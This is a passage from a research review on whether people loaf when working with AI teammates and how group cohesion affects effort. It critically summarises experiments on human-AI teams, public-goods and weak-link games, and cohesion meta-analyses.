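The scenarios also left out the experience of working with the machine. Participants never saw the AI get hundreds of applications right or felt how much work it saved them, and they weren't told how accurate it was. Douer and Meyer's students saw the system's output for every item, and their sense of their own contribution shrank as the system improved. A loan officer who has worked with good software for a year might divide the responsibility differently from someone who has only read a few paragraphs about it.

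If the officer's colleagues and managers judge as the participants did, however, they will hold the officer mostly responsible for a bad loan. Nyilasy and colleagues warn that this could be unfair when the fault lies mainly in the system. The better the software is, the less the officer will have influenced the decisions others blame them for.

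## Do people loaf when an AI joins a working group?

When an AI system joins a group, each member can leave work to the system as well as to colleagues. Researchers have not shown that people in such groups loaf more than they would without the AI. But most of the direct tests are small or rely on self-reported effort, and the large experiments measured group output, which is weak evidence of how hard anyone worked.

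### Tests of loafing with an AI teammate

*Collaboration With AI-Based Teammates* (Siemon and Wank, 2021), an early test, found no significant difference in ratings of effort between people who worked with an AI-based teammate and people who did not. In the transcripts, however, people with the AI teammate made shorter and less detailed contributions. This fits Torka and colleagues' finding that people who reduce their effort in groups do not report it. But people may also write more briefly to a machine because it doesn't need greetings or tact.

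An AI teammate's effect on effort may differ from person to person. *Idle Minds* (Elshan, De Vreede and colleagues, 2025) reports several experiments on whether an AI makes its human teammates loaf. The effect depended on the AI's perceived presence and on people's confidence in what they know (knowledge self-efficacy). Dispensability could explain why confidence matters, since people who doubt their own knowledge have more reason to think the group can do without them. If some people slacken and others work harder, an experiment that reports only average effort may show no effect.

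Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026), in *Generative AI as a Teammate*, concluded that AI does not inherently increase social loafing. In their study, seven groups of four people did a brainstorming and evaluation task on Discord, a text-chat platform, with help from a chatbot based on a large language model. Some participants left work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas.

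Seven groups are enough to show how people use a chatbot, but too few to rule out a loss of effort. Even a comparison of 14 people with the chatbot and 14 without it would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting a loss of 0.44 standard deviations, the average that Karau and Williams found in all-human groups. Researchers would need about 160 people for an 80% chance, and more if the participants worked in groups, because group members influence one another.

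In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether loafing depends on where the AI appears on the screen. Eighteen pairs of friends, colleagues or partners held three discussions by video call with Lisa, a voice agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the "roundtable" layout, Lisa sat at a virtual table with the pair and could speak during lulls. In the "peripheral" layout, she stayed outside the circle until someone invited her in. In the "breakout" layout, each person could consult her only in a private room. The researchers gave one member of each pair a strong preference about what to recommend and the other a flexible one.

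Participants with strong preferences reported less loafing in the roundtable layout than in the other two. Among those with flexible preferences, the difference was not significant. The result comes from 18 people's questionnaire answers and is only just significant. Johnson and colleagues report a p-value of .046, but their test statistic corresponds to .056, so one of the two is probably a misprint. Their text also contradicts a chart caption about which layouts differed.

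The pairs' behavior makes the result harder to interpret. In the peripheral layout, most pairs invited Lisa to the table and left her there, so their discussions became similar to the roundtable ones, and it is not obvious why loafing should have differed. In the breakout layout, pairs often divided up their questions and put them to Lisa separately. People who did this might report leaving work to others even if they were working just as hard. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for choosing one layout over another. It also cannot show whether Lisa's presence lowered anyone's effort, because every discussion included her.

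### Free riding in a public-goods game

Economists often measure free riding with money instead of effort. In a public-goods game, each player decides how much of their own money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players, whether or not they paid in.

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, used a public goods game with four players, who each received 100 tokens in each of ten rounds and chose how many to contribute to a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so each contributed token returned 0.375 tokens to every player. The contributor lost 0.625 tokens, while the group gained 0.5. If all four players contributed everything, each ended the round with 150 tokens, compared with 100 if nobody contributed. A player who contributed nothing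 while the other three contributed everything ended with 212.5, and the others ended with 112.5.

This resembles loafing, because players pool their contributions and nobody can see who gave what. The game also avoids two complications of experiments with real work. The fourth player supplies no information about a right answer, so trust in its judgement cannot matter. A token adds the same amount to the pot however much the others have given, so a generous partner does not make anyone's contribution dispensable. The game therefore tests whether people feel freer to take advantage of a group when one of its members is an AI.

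Each group had three people and one computer-controlled player, which Mutzner and colleagues labelled as either a human or an AI. The player followed a simple rule and used no language model. It always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round.

The 236 participants contributed almost the same amount under both labels. Average contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, as is typical in these games. People paired with an "AI" gave 0.4 tokens less on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 more. Mutzner and colleagues had predicted a clear drop, but they concluded that any effect of the label was smaller than five tokens, or 0.24 standard deviations, which is about half the average loafing effect in all-human groups.

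The equivalence test behind that conclusion was not preregistered. It also treated participants as independent, although the three people in each group saw and responded to the same totals. The true uncertainty is therefore somewhat larger, but the conclusion would probably hold unless members of the same group behaved very similarly. Nearly a fifth of participants doubted that the group was as described. Excluding them still showed no significant effect, though the estimate was less precise.

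People may not have cared about the label because they saw only the group's total after each round and could hardly tell what the fourth player was doing. Even that player's rule made little difference to how much they gave, although one version contributed 100 tokens every round and another contributed none. In an office, colleagues can usually see that the AI drafted a report, and they might respond differently.

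### The machine penalty

In other experiments, people have cooperated less with machines than with humans, a difference that Makovi and colleagues call the machine penalty. Much of the research on cooperation with machines uses two-person games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

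Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a two-person game experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, who sometimes told players the truth about whether their partner was a person or a bot and sometimes lied. The bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when players were told they were bots. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. However, Mutzner and colleagues cite a 2025 prisoner's dilemma experiment by Bazazi and colleagues that found no significant difference in cooperation with human and AI partners.

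The size of the group may matter less than who loses when someone defects. In a two-person game, a player who defects against a bot takes money only from the bot. In the public-goods game, every token a participant kept cost each of the other three players 0.375 tokens. At least two of those players were people, so even a participant who felt no obligation to the AI had a reason to contribute.

Makovi and colleagues found the penalty in groups whose members believed that all their partners were machines, which fits this explanation. Letting players punish one another raised cooperation with machines, but only a combination of punishments and rewards closed the gap. Mutzner and colleagues propose varying the number of AI members in a group, which would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is correct, adding one AI to a team of people should encourage little free riding, but someone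 who works only with AI agents may feel less obliged to do their share.

### More output from less human work

A group with an AI can produce more while its human members do less. *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) shows this with 75 people who brainstormed either alone or with a language model that supplied ideas on request. People with the model did better on quantity, variety, novelty and value when the model's ideas were counted along with their own. They did no better than people who worked alone when only their own ideas were counted, and they may have produced fewer.

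*Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* warns against mistaking a shift in effort for social loafing. People with the model would seem more productive if judged only by the final list, but might seem to have loafed if only the human ideas were counted. Neither conclusion is necessarily right, because they also had to decide what to ask for and which suggestions to keep. Both groups reported a similar mental load.

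### Pairs at Procter & Gamble

Dell'Acqua, who ran the experiment with recruiters, later worked with Ayoubi and colleagues on a much larger study of teams, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026). It analysed a one-day workshop in which 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble developed proposals for real business problems. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair combined a commercial specialist with a research and development specialist. Experts scored each proposal's quality without knowing how it had been produced.

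The table gives average quality in standard deviations above that of one person working without AI.

| | Without AI | With GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 |

Adding a second person raised quality by 0.24 standard deviations without AI, but by only 0.02 with it. Loafing could explain this if each member of a pair left the work to GPT-4 and to the other. The same pattern could also appear if both people worked hard but GPT-4 had already supplied the expertise that the second person would have brought. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Without AI, technical specialists working alone tended to propose technical ideas and commercial specialists commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they had AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues mention diffused accountability as a familiar reason why additional team members contribute less.

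The drop in the second person's value is uncertain. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance alone would produce a drop this large about one time in six. A second person may also still help produce outstanding proposals. About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 8% from individuals with AI, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

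Dell'Acqua and colleagues treated each pair as a single unit, so their results cannot show whether anyone loafed. One member shared a screen and submitted the proposal, and the other could have done half the thinking or almost none. The researchers could still compare how much each member contributed, because they recorded the prompts and transcribed the conversations.

The strongest hint of reduced effort comes from an intermediate step in which participants wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while individuals and pairs with AI did so about 37% of the time. Random choice would pick the best idea 20% of the time. The gap between the best and worst ideas was about the same with and without AI, so AI does not seem to have made the choice harder. People with AI may have thought less carefully about their choice. Dell'Acqua and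 colleagues also suggest that the AI's tendency to flatter may have made people too confident in their first ideas, or that people understood ideas less well when they had not developed them alone.

Many participants also submitted proposals in which more than three-quarters of the sentences came almost unchanged from the AI. That doesn't show how much work went into the proposals. As Dell'Acqua and colleagues note, someone may submit the AI's words after a long series of instructions, checks and corrections.

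### Advertisements made with an AI agent

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, compared pairs of people with pairs made up of one person and an AI agent, which could act in the shared workspace without waiting for instructions. The 2,234 participants had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent, built on GPT-4o, could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images. Ju and Aral did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI, but about 95% of those who worked with the agent and later answered a question about their partner recognised that it was an AI.

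People paired with the agent produced 50% more advertisements per person than people paired with each other. The published totals imply that a person with the agent produced about 5.8, while a pair of people produced about 7.7, or 3.8 each. Because nobody worked alone, the result could mean that the agent helped a great deal or that people in pairs held each other back. The table shows how the interpretation depends on how many advertisements one person could have made alone.

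| One person alone | Output lost by working in a human pair | Output gained by working with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | None | 51% |
| 4.8 | 20% | 21% |
| 5.8 | 34% | None |

In the bottom row, the agent adds nothing and all of the difference comes from losses in the human pairs. That is unlikely, because Ju and Aral cite several studies in which AI made individuals more productive. But a 34% loss is possible, since pairs in the shouting experiment by Latane and colleagues lost the same share of their output. Some of the loss in human pairs could come from coordination rather than loafing, because both partners had to confirm each advertisement before submitting it.

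In Ju and Aral's logs, people with the agent made 73% fewer edits to the text and sent 56% more messages, and the agent wrote 58% of the text. In human pairs, the average partner's share was necessarily 50%, because the two shares add up to 100%. It would stay at 50% even if both people wrote half as much, so it cannot measure loafing in those pairs.

The drop in editing may not mean that people did less, because they may have moved much of their typing to the chat. Those with the agent made about 1,030 fewer changes to the text and sent about 13 more messages. If each change was a single keystroke, the extra messages would need to average about 80 characters to replace the lost typing. One request that Ju and Aral quote, for a picture of a professional-looking person at a desk, is almost that long.

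People seem to have delegated more when they saw the agent doing well. Around the times they praised its work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points. Praise had no such effect in human pairs. Independent raters judged the text of advertisements made with the agent to be better and the images slightly worse. Handing over the writing was therefore reasonable, although good text could then hide a person's lack of effort.

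### Knowledge that only people have

Group members should find it harder to leave the work to an AI when they know things that it does not. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) varied this with a hidden-profile task, in which every member receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts point towards the wrong choice, so the group can identify the right one only by combining what each member knows.

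Zercher and colleagues ran an experiment with 215 people in 81 teams, some of which had an AI member based on ChatGPT. Teams with the AI made more accurate decisions than all-human teams when the relevant knowledge was concentrated in the AI, but did no better when it was unevenly distributed among the people and the AI. The researchers attribute this lack of improvement partly to mistrust of the AI and poor use of its information.

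The AI therefore helped most when people's knowledge was least needed. A team that asked the AI for the answer and stopped talking might have done as well as one that discussed every fact. When the knowledge was spread out, people's contributions mattered more, which should have encouraged them to try harder. But a team can try hard and still choose wrongly because it distrusts a useful fact. Zercher and colleagues filmed the discussions and kept the chat logs, which would be better evidence of effort than whether the team chose correctly.

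### Would a stronger AI make people loaf more?

The experiments at Procter & Gamble and with the advertisements used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and Lisa also ran on GPT-4o. These models are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. If people try less hard when they feel dispensable, the experiments may underestimate how much effort falls with current systems. A weak AI can make people work harder to compensate, as the less accurate system may have done for Dell'Acqua's recruiters.

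A better AI makes every member of a group more dispensable. Suppose that a colleague finds half of the errors in a report and an AI independently finds 80% of them. Together they leave 10% of the errors for a third reader to find. If the AI improves to 95%, they leave only 2.5%, so the third reader finds a quarter as many errors by reading just as carefully.

As with the welding inspector, spending less time for that reason would not by itself be loafing. To isolate loafing, researchers would need to compare people who work alone using an AI with people who do the same task in a group using the same AI. The experiment at Procter & Gamble included both arrangements, but its published results do not include a measure of how hard each person worked. Repeating the comparison with weaker and stronger models, while recording each person's work, would show whether a better AI makes people leave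 more to their colleagues as well as to the AI.

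## Does group cohesion reduce loafing in all-human groups?

Cohesion probably reduces loafing in all-human groups, but few experiments have tested this directly. Those experiments also suggest that people who would work harder to make up for a stranger's poor performance may hold back when a friend is doing badly. Much more research links cohesion to better group performance, but groups can perform better for reasons other than reduced loafing.

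The Collective Effort Model predicts that cohesion reduces loafing. In the model, effort in a group depends partly on how much people value its results, and members who value their group should value its success more. Bates and Wheeler, in *The Effects of Team-Building and Personality on Social Loafing*, list enjoyment, satisfaction and a feeling of connectedness among the outcomes people may value, so doing one's share can be rewarding even if the group wins nothing.

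The model also implies a limit on how much cohesion can reduce loafing. Caring more about the team does not make a member's effort more necessary to its success. In the welding example, even an inspector who bore the whole loss from missed faults tried far less hard with a good aid than without one, and a capable colleague would have the same effect.

### Working with friends

In their 1993 meta-analysis, Karau and Williams found less loafing in groups that members valued more. But they were comparing different studies, and those that used friends or teammates may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as the task. In 1997 they published two experiments that compared friends with strangers on the same task. Jellison (2002) describes both in *Concerns About Implied Negative Evaluation of Friends Versus Social Comparison*.

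In the first study, secretarial students did a typing task either with strangers or with the classmates they most wanted to work with. They tended to work harder with friends, whether the experimenters pooled their output or kept it separate. This is not a reduction in loafing, because friendship seems to have raised effort in both conditions.

In the second experiment, pairs thought of ideas, and participants expected their partner to be good or bad at the task. The friends were close friends of the opposite sex.

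| Partner | Expected to do well | Expected to do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Less effort when work was pooled | More effort when work was pooled |
| Close friend | Worked harder, pooled or separate | Worked less hard, pooled or separate |

Strangers loafed with a capable partner and compensated for a weak one, as earlier research would predict. Friends instead matched the level they expected of their partner, so cohesion removed both the loss of effort with a strong partner and the gain with a weak one. These results suggest that a manager who wants a strong worker to make up for a weak one should not pair close friends.

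Jellison considered two explanations for the matching. People may hold back to spare a friend's feelings, because if one member of a pair works hard and the pair still fails, the other is obviously to blame. This could also happen when friends work separately, since they can compare scores afterwards. Alternatively, people may use a friend's performance as a guide to how well they should expect to do. Jellison tested these explanations by varying how similar a partner seemed and timing how long people persisted at a task. He found indirect support for the first explanation but no strong evidence of social compensation, so there was little compensation for friendship to suppress.

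If people hold back to avoid embarrassing a friend, they should do so less outside the laboratory when the stakes are high enough that the friend would rather succeed than avoid embarrassment. Colleagues who get on well but are not close friends may also feel less need to protect one another. Close friends of the opposite sex doing a task with nothing at stake are probably an extreme case.

### Cohesion between strangers

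Organisations can rarely staff a team with friends, so Karau and Hart (1998) tested whether a short exercise can create enough cohesion to reduce loafing. Pairs first talked about gun control. In the high-cohesion condition, the partners shared a view and worked out how to persuade outsiders of it. In the low-cohesion condition, each partner tried to convert the other. A third set of pairs discussed the arguments on both sides. Everyone then listed as many uses for a knife as they could, either for a pooled total or for a separate score.

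Low-cohesion pairs loafed, while high-cohesion pairs did about equally well under both arrangements. This is the most direct evidence that cohesion can prevent loafing, because the experimenters created the cohesion themselves and, encouragingly, needed only one conversation to do it.

This result should be read cautiously for two reasons. The low-cohesion partners had just been arguing, so some of the difference may come from irritation with an opponent rather than loyalty to an ally. Also, Jellison describes the high-cohesion pairs as doing "moderately well" in both conditions. A gap between pooled and separate work can close because people try harder when their work is pooled or less hard when it is separate. If friendly partners avoid outdoing each other, the gap may have closed partly because they put less effort into separate work, which would not benefit an employer.

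Bates and Wheeler also describe a 1987 rope-pulling experiment in which Holt let groups interact for several minutes before pulling. Only four of the 30 groups pulled below their potential, whereas Ringelmann's groups of eight had pulled at about half of theirs. But people who have talked can also agree on when to pull, so better coordination may explain part of the improvement.

Bates and Wheeler tested a team-building exercise in their own experiment, a student project at Hanover College. They assigned 38 students to 12 groups. Half of the groups spent 15 minutes reproducing a picture of Bugs Bunny at twice its size, with each member responsible for one piece that had to fit the others. In the other groups, each student coloured in a picture alone. All the students then listed uses for a piece of string, with either pooled or separate scores. Those who had coloured alone did not loaf, so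 the experiment could not show whether team-building reduces loafing.

The comparison had only nine or ten students in each condition, so it had about a one-in-seven chance of detecting loafing of average strength.

Detecting loafing takes about 160 people, but showing that cohesion prevents it takes far more, because researchers have to measure the loss of effort in both cohesive and non-cohesive groups and compare the two. They need about 650 people if cohesion eliminates the loss, and about 2,600 if it only halves it. Laboratory experiments on loafing are rarely close to that size, so a study that finds no loafing in cohesive groups may have been too small to detect it.

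### Commitment to the task or liking for the members?

If cohesion helps, a manager needs to know which kind to encourage. In 1984 Stephen Zaccaro had small groups fold paper into "moon tents" and varied how attractive the task seemed. People in groups of four made fewer tents each than people in pairs when the task seemed unattractive, but not when it seemed attractive. However, in the attractive version the experimenter also described the task as more relevant and told groups that they were competing with another group, and competition alone might make people fold faster.

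Zaccaro and Lowe later used the same task to vary task cohesion and social cohesion separately. Groups made more paper tents when they were strongly committed to the task, but not when their members liked one another. Liking can do little to improve paper folding, since nobody needs help or advice, and friends who chat while they work may fold fewer tents.

Liking may matter more when members have to listen to one another. Zaccaro and McCoy studied a task in which a group could succeed if just one member knew the right answer, and groups seemed to need both task and interpersonal cohesion. Someone has to care enough to work out the answer, and the others have to be willing to accept it. Checking a colleague's work is somewhat similar, because finding a mistake is useless if the colleague will not accept the correction.

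*The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* (Mullen and Copper, 1995) combined 66 tests from 49 papers, covering 8,702 people. It included only studies that measured performance objectively or used ratings from someone outside the group. More cohesive groups performed better in 61 of the 66 tests, but the average correlation was small.

| Type of group | Average correlation between cohesion and performance |
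|---|---|
| All groups | .25 |
| Artificial groups, cohesion created by the experimenters | .22 |
| Artificial groups, cohesion only measured | .16 |
| Real groups, cohesion only measured | .27 |
| Sports teams | .54 |
| Military groups | .23 |

Commitment to the task accounted for most of the relation. Liking and pride in the group contributed little once the analysis separated the three. This supports the moon-tent result across a much wider range of groups, and it suggests that social events are unlikely to raise output unless they also strengthen commitment to the work.

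Mullen and Copper also asked whether cohesion helps people coordinate. If so, it should matter most where members depend closely on one another. They found little difference between groups that needed a lot of interaction (.25) and groups that needed little (.22). Coordination therefore does not seem to be the main reason why cohesive groups perform better, which makes greater effort a likelier explanation. However, these studies did not measure loafing, because they compared groups with other groups and not with people working alone.

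### Does success create cohesion?

Success may make a team more cohesive. In studies that measured both cohesion and performance more than once, Mullen and Copper found that earlier performance predicted later cohesion better than earlier cohesion predicted later performance. The high figure for sports teams fits this, since their members learn every week whether they have won or lost.

Success cannot explain the whole relation, though. When experimenters created cohesion before the work began, performance could not have influenced it, yet the correlation was still .22. Mullen and Copper emphasise that this was lower than the correlation in studies that only measured cohesion, which is expected if success explains some of the relation in those studies. But among artificial groups, which allow a fairer comparison, created cohesion was more strongly related to performance than measured cohesion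 was. The overall difference therefore seems to come from the real groups, whose members had a shared history and would meet again.

A correlation of .22 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations between groups with high and low cohesion. Psychologists call an effect of this size small, but it can still be useful. It is close to the average loss from loafing in the 1993 meta-analysis (0.44), but this is a coincidence and does not show that cohesion cancels loafing, because the first figure describes differences between groups and the second describes differences between individuals.

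### When everyone depends on the least effort

Economists have recently run larger and more careful studies of cohesion, in which groups play a game instead of doing a task. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2022), in *Measuring “Group Cohesion” to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships*, asked 260 students to play in groups of four. They recruited the students in groups of four acquaintances, kept 47 of these groups together, and split up the rest to form 18 new groups of people who mostly did not know one another.

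The researchers measured cohesion with a scale that psychologists call "oneness". Each student looked at seven pairs of circles, from barely touching to almost completely overlapping, and chose the pair that best represented their connection with another member. They also rated from 1 to 7 the extent to which they would use the word "we" to describe the two of them. The oneness score is the average of the two answers. A group's cohesion is the average of the lowest score that each member gave to anyone else, so a single outsider lowers it considerably. The groups of acquaintances averaged 3.8 and the mixed groups 1.8.

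The game is a weak-link game, in which the group's result depends on whoever does least. Gächter and colleagues compare it to preparing an aircraft for take-off, since the plane cannot leave until the slowest worker has finished. Each player secretly chose an effort level from 1 to 5 and earned

190 − 50 × (own effort) + 60 × (lowest effort in the group)

points. "Effort" here is a number that costs points and involves no actual work. The table gives some of the payoffs.

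| Own effort | Lowest effort is 1 | Lowest effort is 3 | Lowest effort is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | – | – |
| 3 | 100 | 220 | – |
| 5 | 0 | 120 | 240 |

If all four players choose 5, each earns 240 points. If one of them drops to 1, that player earns 200 and the other three earn nothing. Everyone would therefore prefer that all choose 5, but choosing 5 is risky. A player who expects each of the others to choose either 5 or 1 should choose 5 over 1 only if there is at least a five-in-six chance that all three will choose 5. If the three decide independently, the player must be about 94% sure of each one.

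Players chose an effort level eight times and learned their group's lowest effort after each round. By the last round, 16 of the 18 mixed groups had fallen to the minimum of 1. The more cohesive groups did much better. In a statistical model that also used data from a replication, the chance of ending at the minimum was about 93% for a group with the lowest possible cohesion and under 12% for one with the highest. The second figure extrapolates from the first study's data, in which no group scored above 5.5 out of 7 for cohesion. Even in groups that scored above 4, individual effort averaged only about 3 by the end.

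Because the finding was new, Gächter and colleagues preregistered a replication and hired an independent laboratory in Birmingham to run it with 276 new participants. Cohesion was again related to effort, somewhat less strongly in the last round but still clearly. In another experiment with 172 people, Gächter and colleagues measured oneness both a week before the game and after it. The scores hardly changed, so success in the game had not created the cohesion.

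They also looked at what it would cost to get the same effort from strangers. Raising each person's reward for each extra level of minimum effort from 60 points to 220 produced about as much effort as the model predicts for a group with a cohesion score of 6. The sums were small, however. Over eight rounds, a group that always chose effort level 5 would earn 64 pence more per person than one that always chose level 1.

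Plans to share winnings are unlikely to explain most of the result. Such plans would make it safer for friends to choose a high number, but informal plans are seldom certain. Gächter and colleagues tested the effect of sharing by pooling and dividing strangers' earnings. When players knew their earnings would be shared, their minimum effort averaged 2.73, about what the model predicts for a cohesion score of nearly 5. When there was only a 50% chance of sharing, the average was just above 1.

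In the replication, players also guessed the group's lowest effort in each round. Afterwards, they divided money between themselves and another member, which measured their social preferences, or how much they cared about others' earnings. Beliefs about what the others would do accounted for about 56% of the relation between cohesion and effort. Social preferences accounted for about 27%, but only because people who cared more about others also expected more effort from them. These results suggest that members of cohesive groups choose high effort mainly because they trust one another to do the same.

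Gächter and colleagues call this breakdown tentative, with good reason. In 2017 they had favoured social preferences as the explanation, and an experiment by Chen and Chen with artificially created groups had also supported this. Players stated their beliefs in every round, so from the second round on they had seen the lowest effort in their group in earlier rounds. Some of what the analysis counts as an effect of beliefs on effort may therefore be an effect of past effort on beliefs. The wider result is also only a correlation, so acquaintances who feel close may differ from other acquaintances in unmeasured ways. Fifteen background characteristics, including age, nationality and field of study, did not explain the result.

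Trust of this kind should lessen one cause of lost effort, the fear that teammates will free ride. In experiments by Norbert Kerr, people reduced their effort when they thought a capable partner was free riding on them, and some preferred failing to being the "sucker" who did all the work.

Trust may have the opposite effect when one person's work can replace another's. In the weak-link game every member is indispensable, so people who expect the others to work hard have a reason to do the same. But an inspector who expects a colleague to check the same part thoroughly has a reason to look less closely, as people in the Berlin control room did when they heard that their partner was motivated. The weak-link results are therefore good evidence about teams such as aircraft crews preparing for take-off, but poor evidence about people who double-check each other.

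### Cohesive groups that agree to do little

Cohesion makes members more willing to do whatever the group wants. In an experiment that Stanley Schachter and colleagues published in 1951, women made cardboard checkerboards and received notes, seemingly from their co-workers, urging them either to speed up or to slow down. The notes to speed up had about the same effect in cohesive and less cohesive groups, but the notes to slow down had a larger effect in cohesive groups.

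Stanley Seashore found a similar pattern in a survey of 228 work groups at a machinery manufacturer. Members of cohesive groups differed less from each other in output than members of other groups did, but cohesive groups were more likely to be well above or below the factory average. They tended to be above it when members felt the company supported them. A cohesive team that distrusts its managers may therefore be harder to motivate than a group of strangers. Mullen and Copper left out experimental conditions that varied something besides cohesion, so their average correlation does not cover cases where a cohesive group wants to do less.

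Cohesion can also damage judgement without reducing effort. The psychologist Irving Janis used the word groupthink for cases where members value agreement so much that they stop questioning the group's plan. A standard example is the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. President Kennedy and his advisers expected Cubans to welcome the invaders, relied largely on exiles who told them so, and gave dissenters little chance to speak. It is hard to tell from one case whether cohesion was to blame, since people also keep quiet in front of a president they barely know. But reluctance to contradict a friend would be a particular problem in a team whose job is to find mistakes, because a member can check the work carefully and still not report a fault.

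## What does a machine do to group cohesion, and does cohesion still help?

When an AI system joins a small group, the people in it tend to feel less attached to the group and may talk to one another less. Most of the evidence comes from students doing short tasks and from people imagining a workplace. In several experiments the AI also took a person's place, so the missing colleague may explain part of the effect. Nobody appears to have directly tested whether cohesion still reduces loafing when a machine does some of the work.

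### Can a machine belong to a cohesive group?

Commitment to the work and liking among members have no obvious meaning for a program that flags faulty welds. Lakhmani, Neubauer and colleagues (2022) reviewed the research on human teams in *Cohesion in human–autonomy teams*. They argued that it offers a foundation for studying teams with an autonomous member, but that cohesion will probably work differently in them. Hardly anyone had studied such teams, so the review ends with questions for future research.

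Several of the same researchers, at the US Army Research Laboratory, then built a questionnaire. In *Measuring Cohesion in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Neubauer, Lakhmani and colleagues (2023) sorted 134 items from existing scales for human teams into five categories. Task cohesion, interpersonal cohesion and structural cohesion (which covers matters such as shared norms and relations with leaders) were familiar categories. The other two were complementarity (the sense that members supply what others lack) and resilience. They thought task cohesion would carry over to machines most easily because it requires only joint goals. They expected pride in the team to matter less, partly because working with an autonomous system will bring less status as such systems become common.

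Eleven experts cut the list to 82 items. Then 294 West Point cadets watched video clips of cohesive and non-cohesive human-robot teams and rated each team as if they belonged to it. The clips seem to have come from the animated series *Star Wars: The Clone Wars*, since the researchers asked the cadets how well they knew it. Berg, Neubauer and colleagues analysed the two new headings, resilience and complementarity, in *Psychometric Properties of Team Resilience and Team Complementarity as Human-Autonomy Team Cohesion*. To pass, an item had to agree with others on the same topic, keep its meaning from clip to clip, and distinguish the cohesive teams from the rest. It also had to correlate with an established cohesion scale without duplicating it. Four complementarity items passed. Only one part of resilience, confidence in what the team could achieve together, measured well.

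The cadets were judging fictional teams, so the study shows that people can recognise cohesion when it is acted out in a mixed team, but not that real teams develop it. Including complementarity is also a problem when studying loafing. People who believe that each member supplies something the others lack must also believe that their own work is needed, so they would not feel dispensable. If teams with high scores worked harder, the bond between members might not be the reason.

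In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people saw an AI system by describing it as either a tool or a teammate. Participants imagined a working day with the system in recruitment or research. The description made almost no difference. On a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), people who read about a teammate rated the AI 31 on average, and people who read about a tool rated it 28.

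Participants who did see the AI as more of a teammate reported much more cohesion (r = .80). This is only a correlation, and the two questionnaires overlapped. One item on the teammate scale was about forming "a social unit" with the AI, and one on the cohesion scale was about having a good relationship with it. Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation to about .92, which suggests that the two scales measured nearly the same thing. The cohesion was also between one person and a program. Hoffmann and colleagues did not ask whether people on a team would feel closer to one another, and an AI could make them less close even if they all liked it.

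### Belonging when an AI takes a seat

In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, published in July 2026, Nia Nixon and colleagues tested how an AI teammate affects the people on its team. The consultant Scott Graffius describes and criticises the experiment in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026). Sixteen teams had two students and an AI called Clever Lamarr, which ran on one of Google's smaller models, and 17 teams had three students. Each team discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue by text chat for 18 minutes. The AI talked the most and contributed the least new information. Students who worked with it responded less to one another and reported less belonging and lower status than students in the all-human teams. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued its teammates felt.

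These students also had one human teammate instead of two. If all three members of a team talk equally, a student in a team with an AI receives only half of their messages from a person, compared with all of them in an all-human team. That alone could lower belonging, however well the AI behaved. Graffius raises the same problem and notes that calculating the results per student does not remove it. Pairs of students without an AI would have been a useful third group. Nobody varied how much the AI talked, either, so students who already felt undervalued may have talked less, leaving the AI with a larger share of the messages.

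*Sharing a work team with robots* (Savela, Kaakinen and colleagues, 2020) found a similar effect when two samples of about 1,000 Americans each imagined being in a team. In the first study, participants imagined joining a new team with four other people, with three people and a robot, or with four robots. People identified less with a team that included a robot. How much they identified with such a team was also related to their attitudes to robots, technical expertise and personality.

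Here too, the robot replaced a person, so the comparison combines the effects of losing a teammate and gaining a machine. That is useful for an employer considering such a replacement, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a team keeps all its members and adds an AI.

An earlier experiment from Nixon's laboratory shows how an AI can take part constantly without fitting in. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 teams of three students with 37 teams made up of two students and a GPT-4 agent. The teams ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon or in a frozen wilderness. The agent's messages were nearly three times as long as the students' and often repetitive, a pattern the researchers call "socially detached". When one student praised the finished list with the slang word "fire", the agent took the word literally and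 explained that fire cannot burn on the moon.

Once students realised that their teammate was an AI, many used it as a secretary, asking it to put the list in order or to confirm a decision. Choi and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that these students did less of the reasoning themselves. Students with an AI teammate also used more social language than students in all-human teams. The researchers interpreted this as the students taking on a more social role, but the category includes words such as "please" and "tell", which people also use to give a secretary instructions.

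These students were about as responsive as those in all-human teams, unlike the students who worked with Clever Lamarr. This may be because the earlier experiment seems to have counted responses to any teammate, including the AI, whereas the later finding was about how students responded to one another. People may reply as often as before but direct some of those replies to the machine.

### Less talk between colleagues

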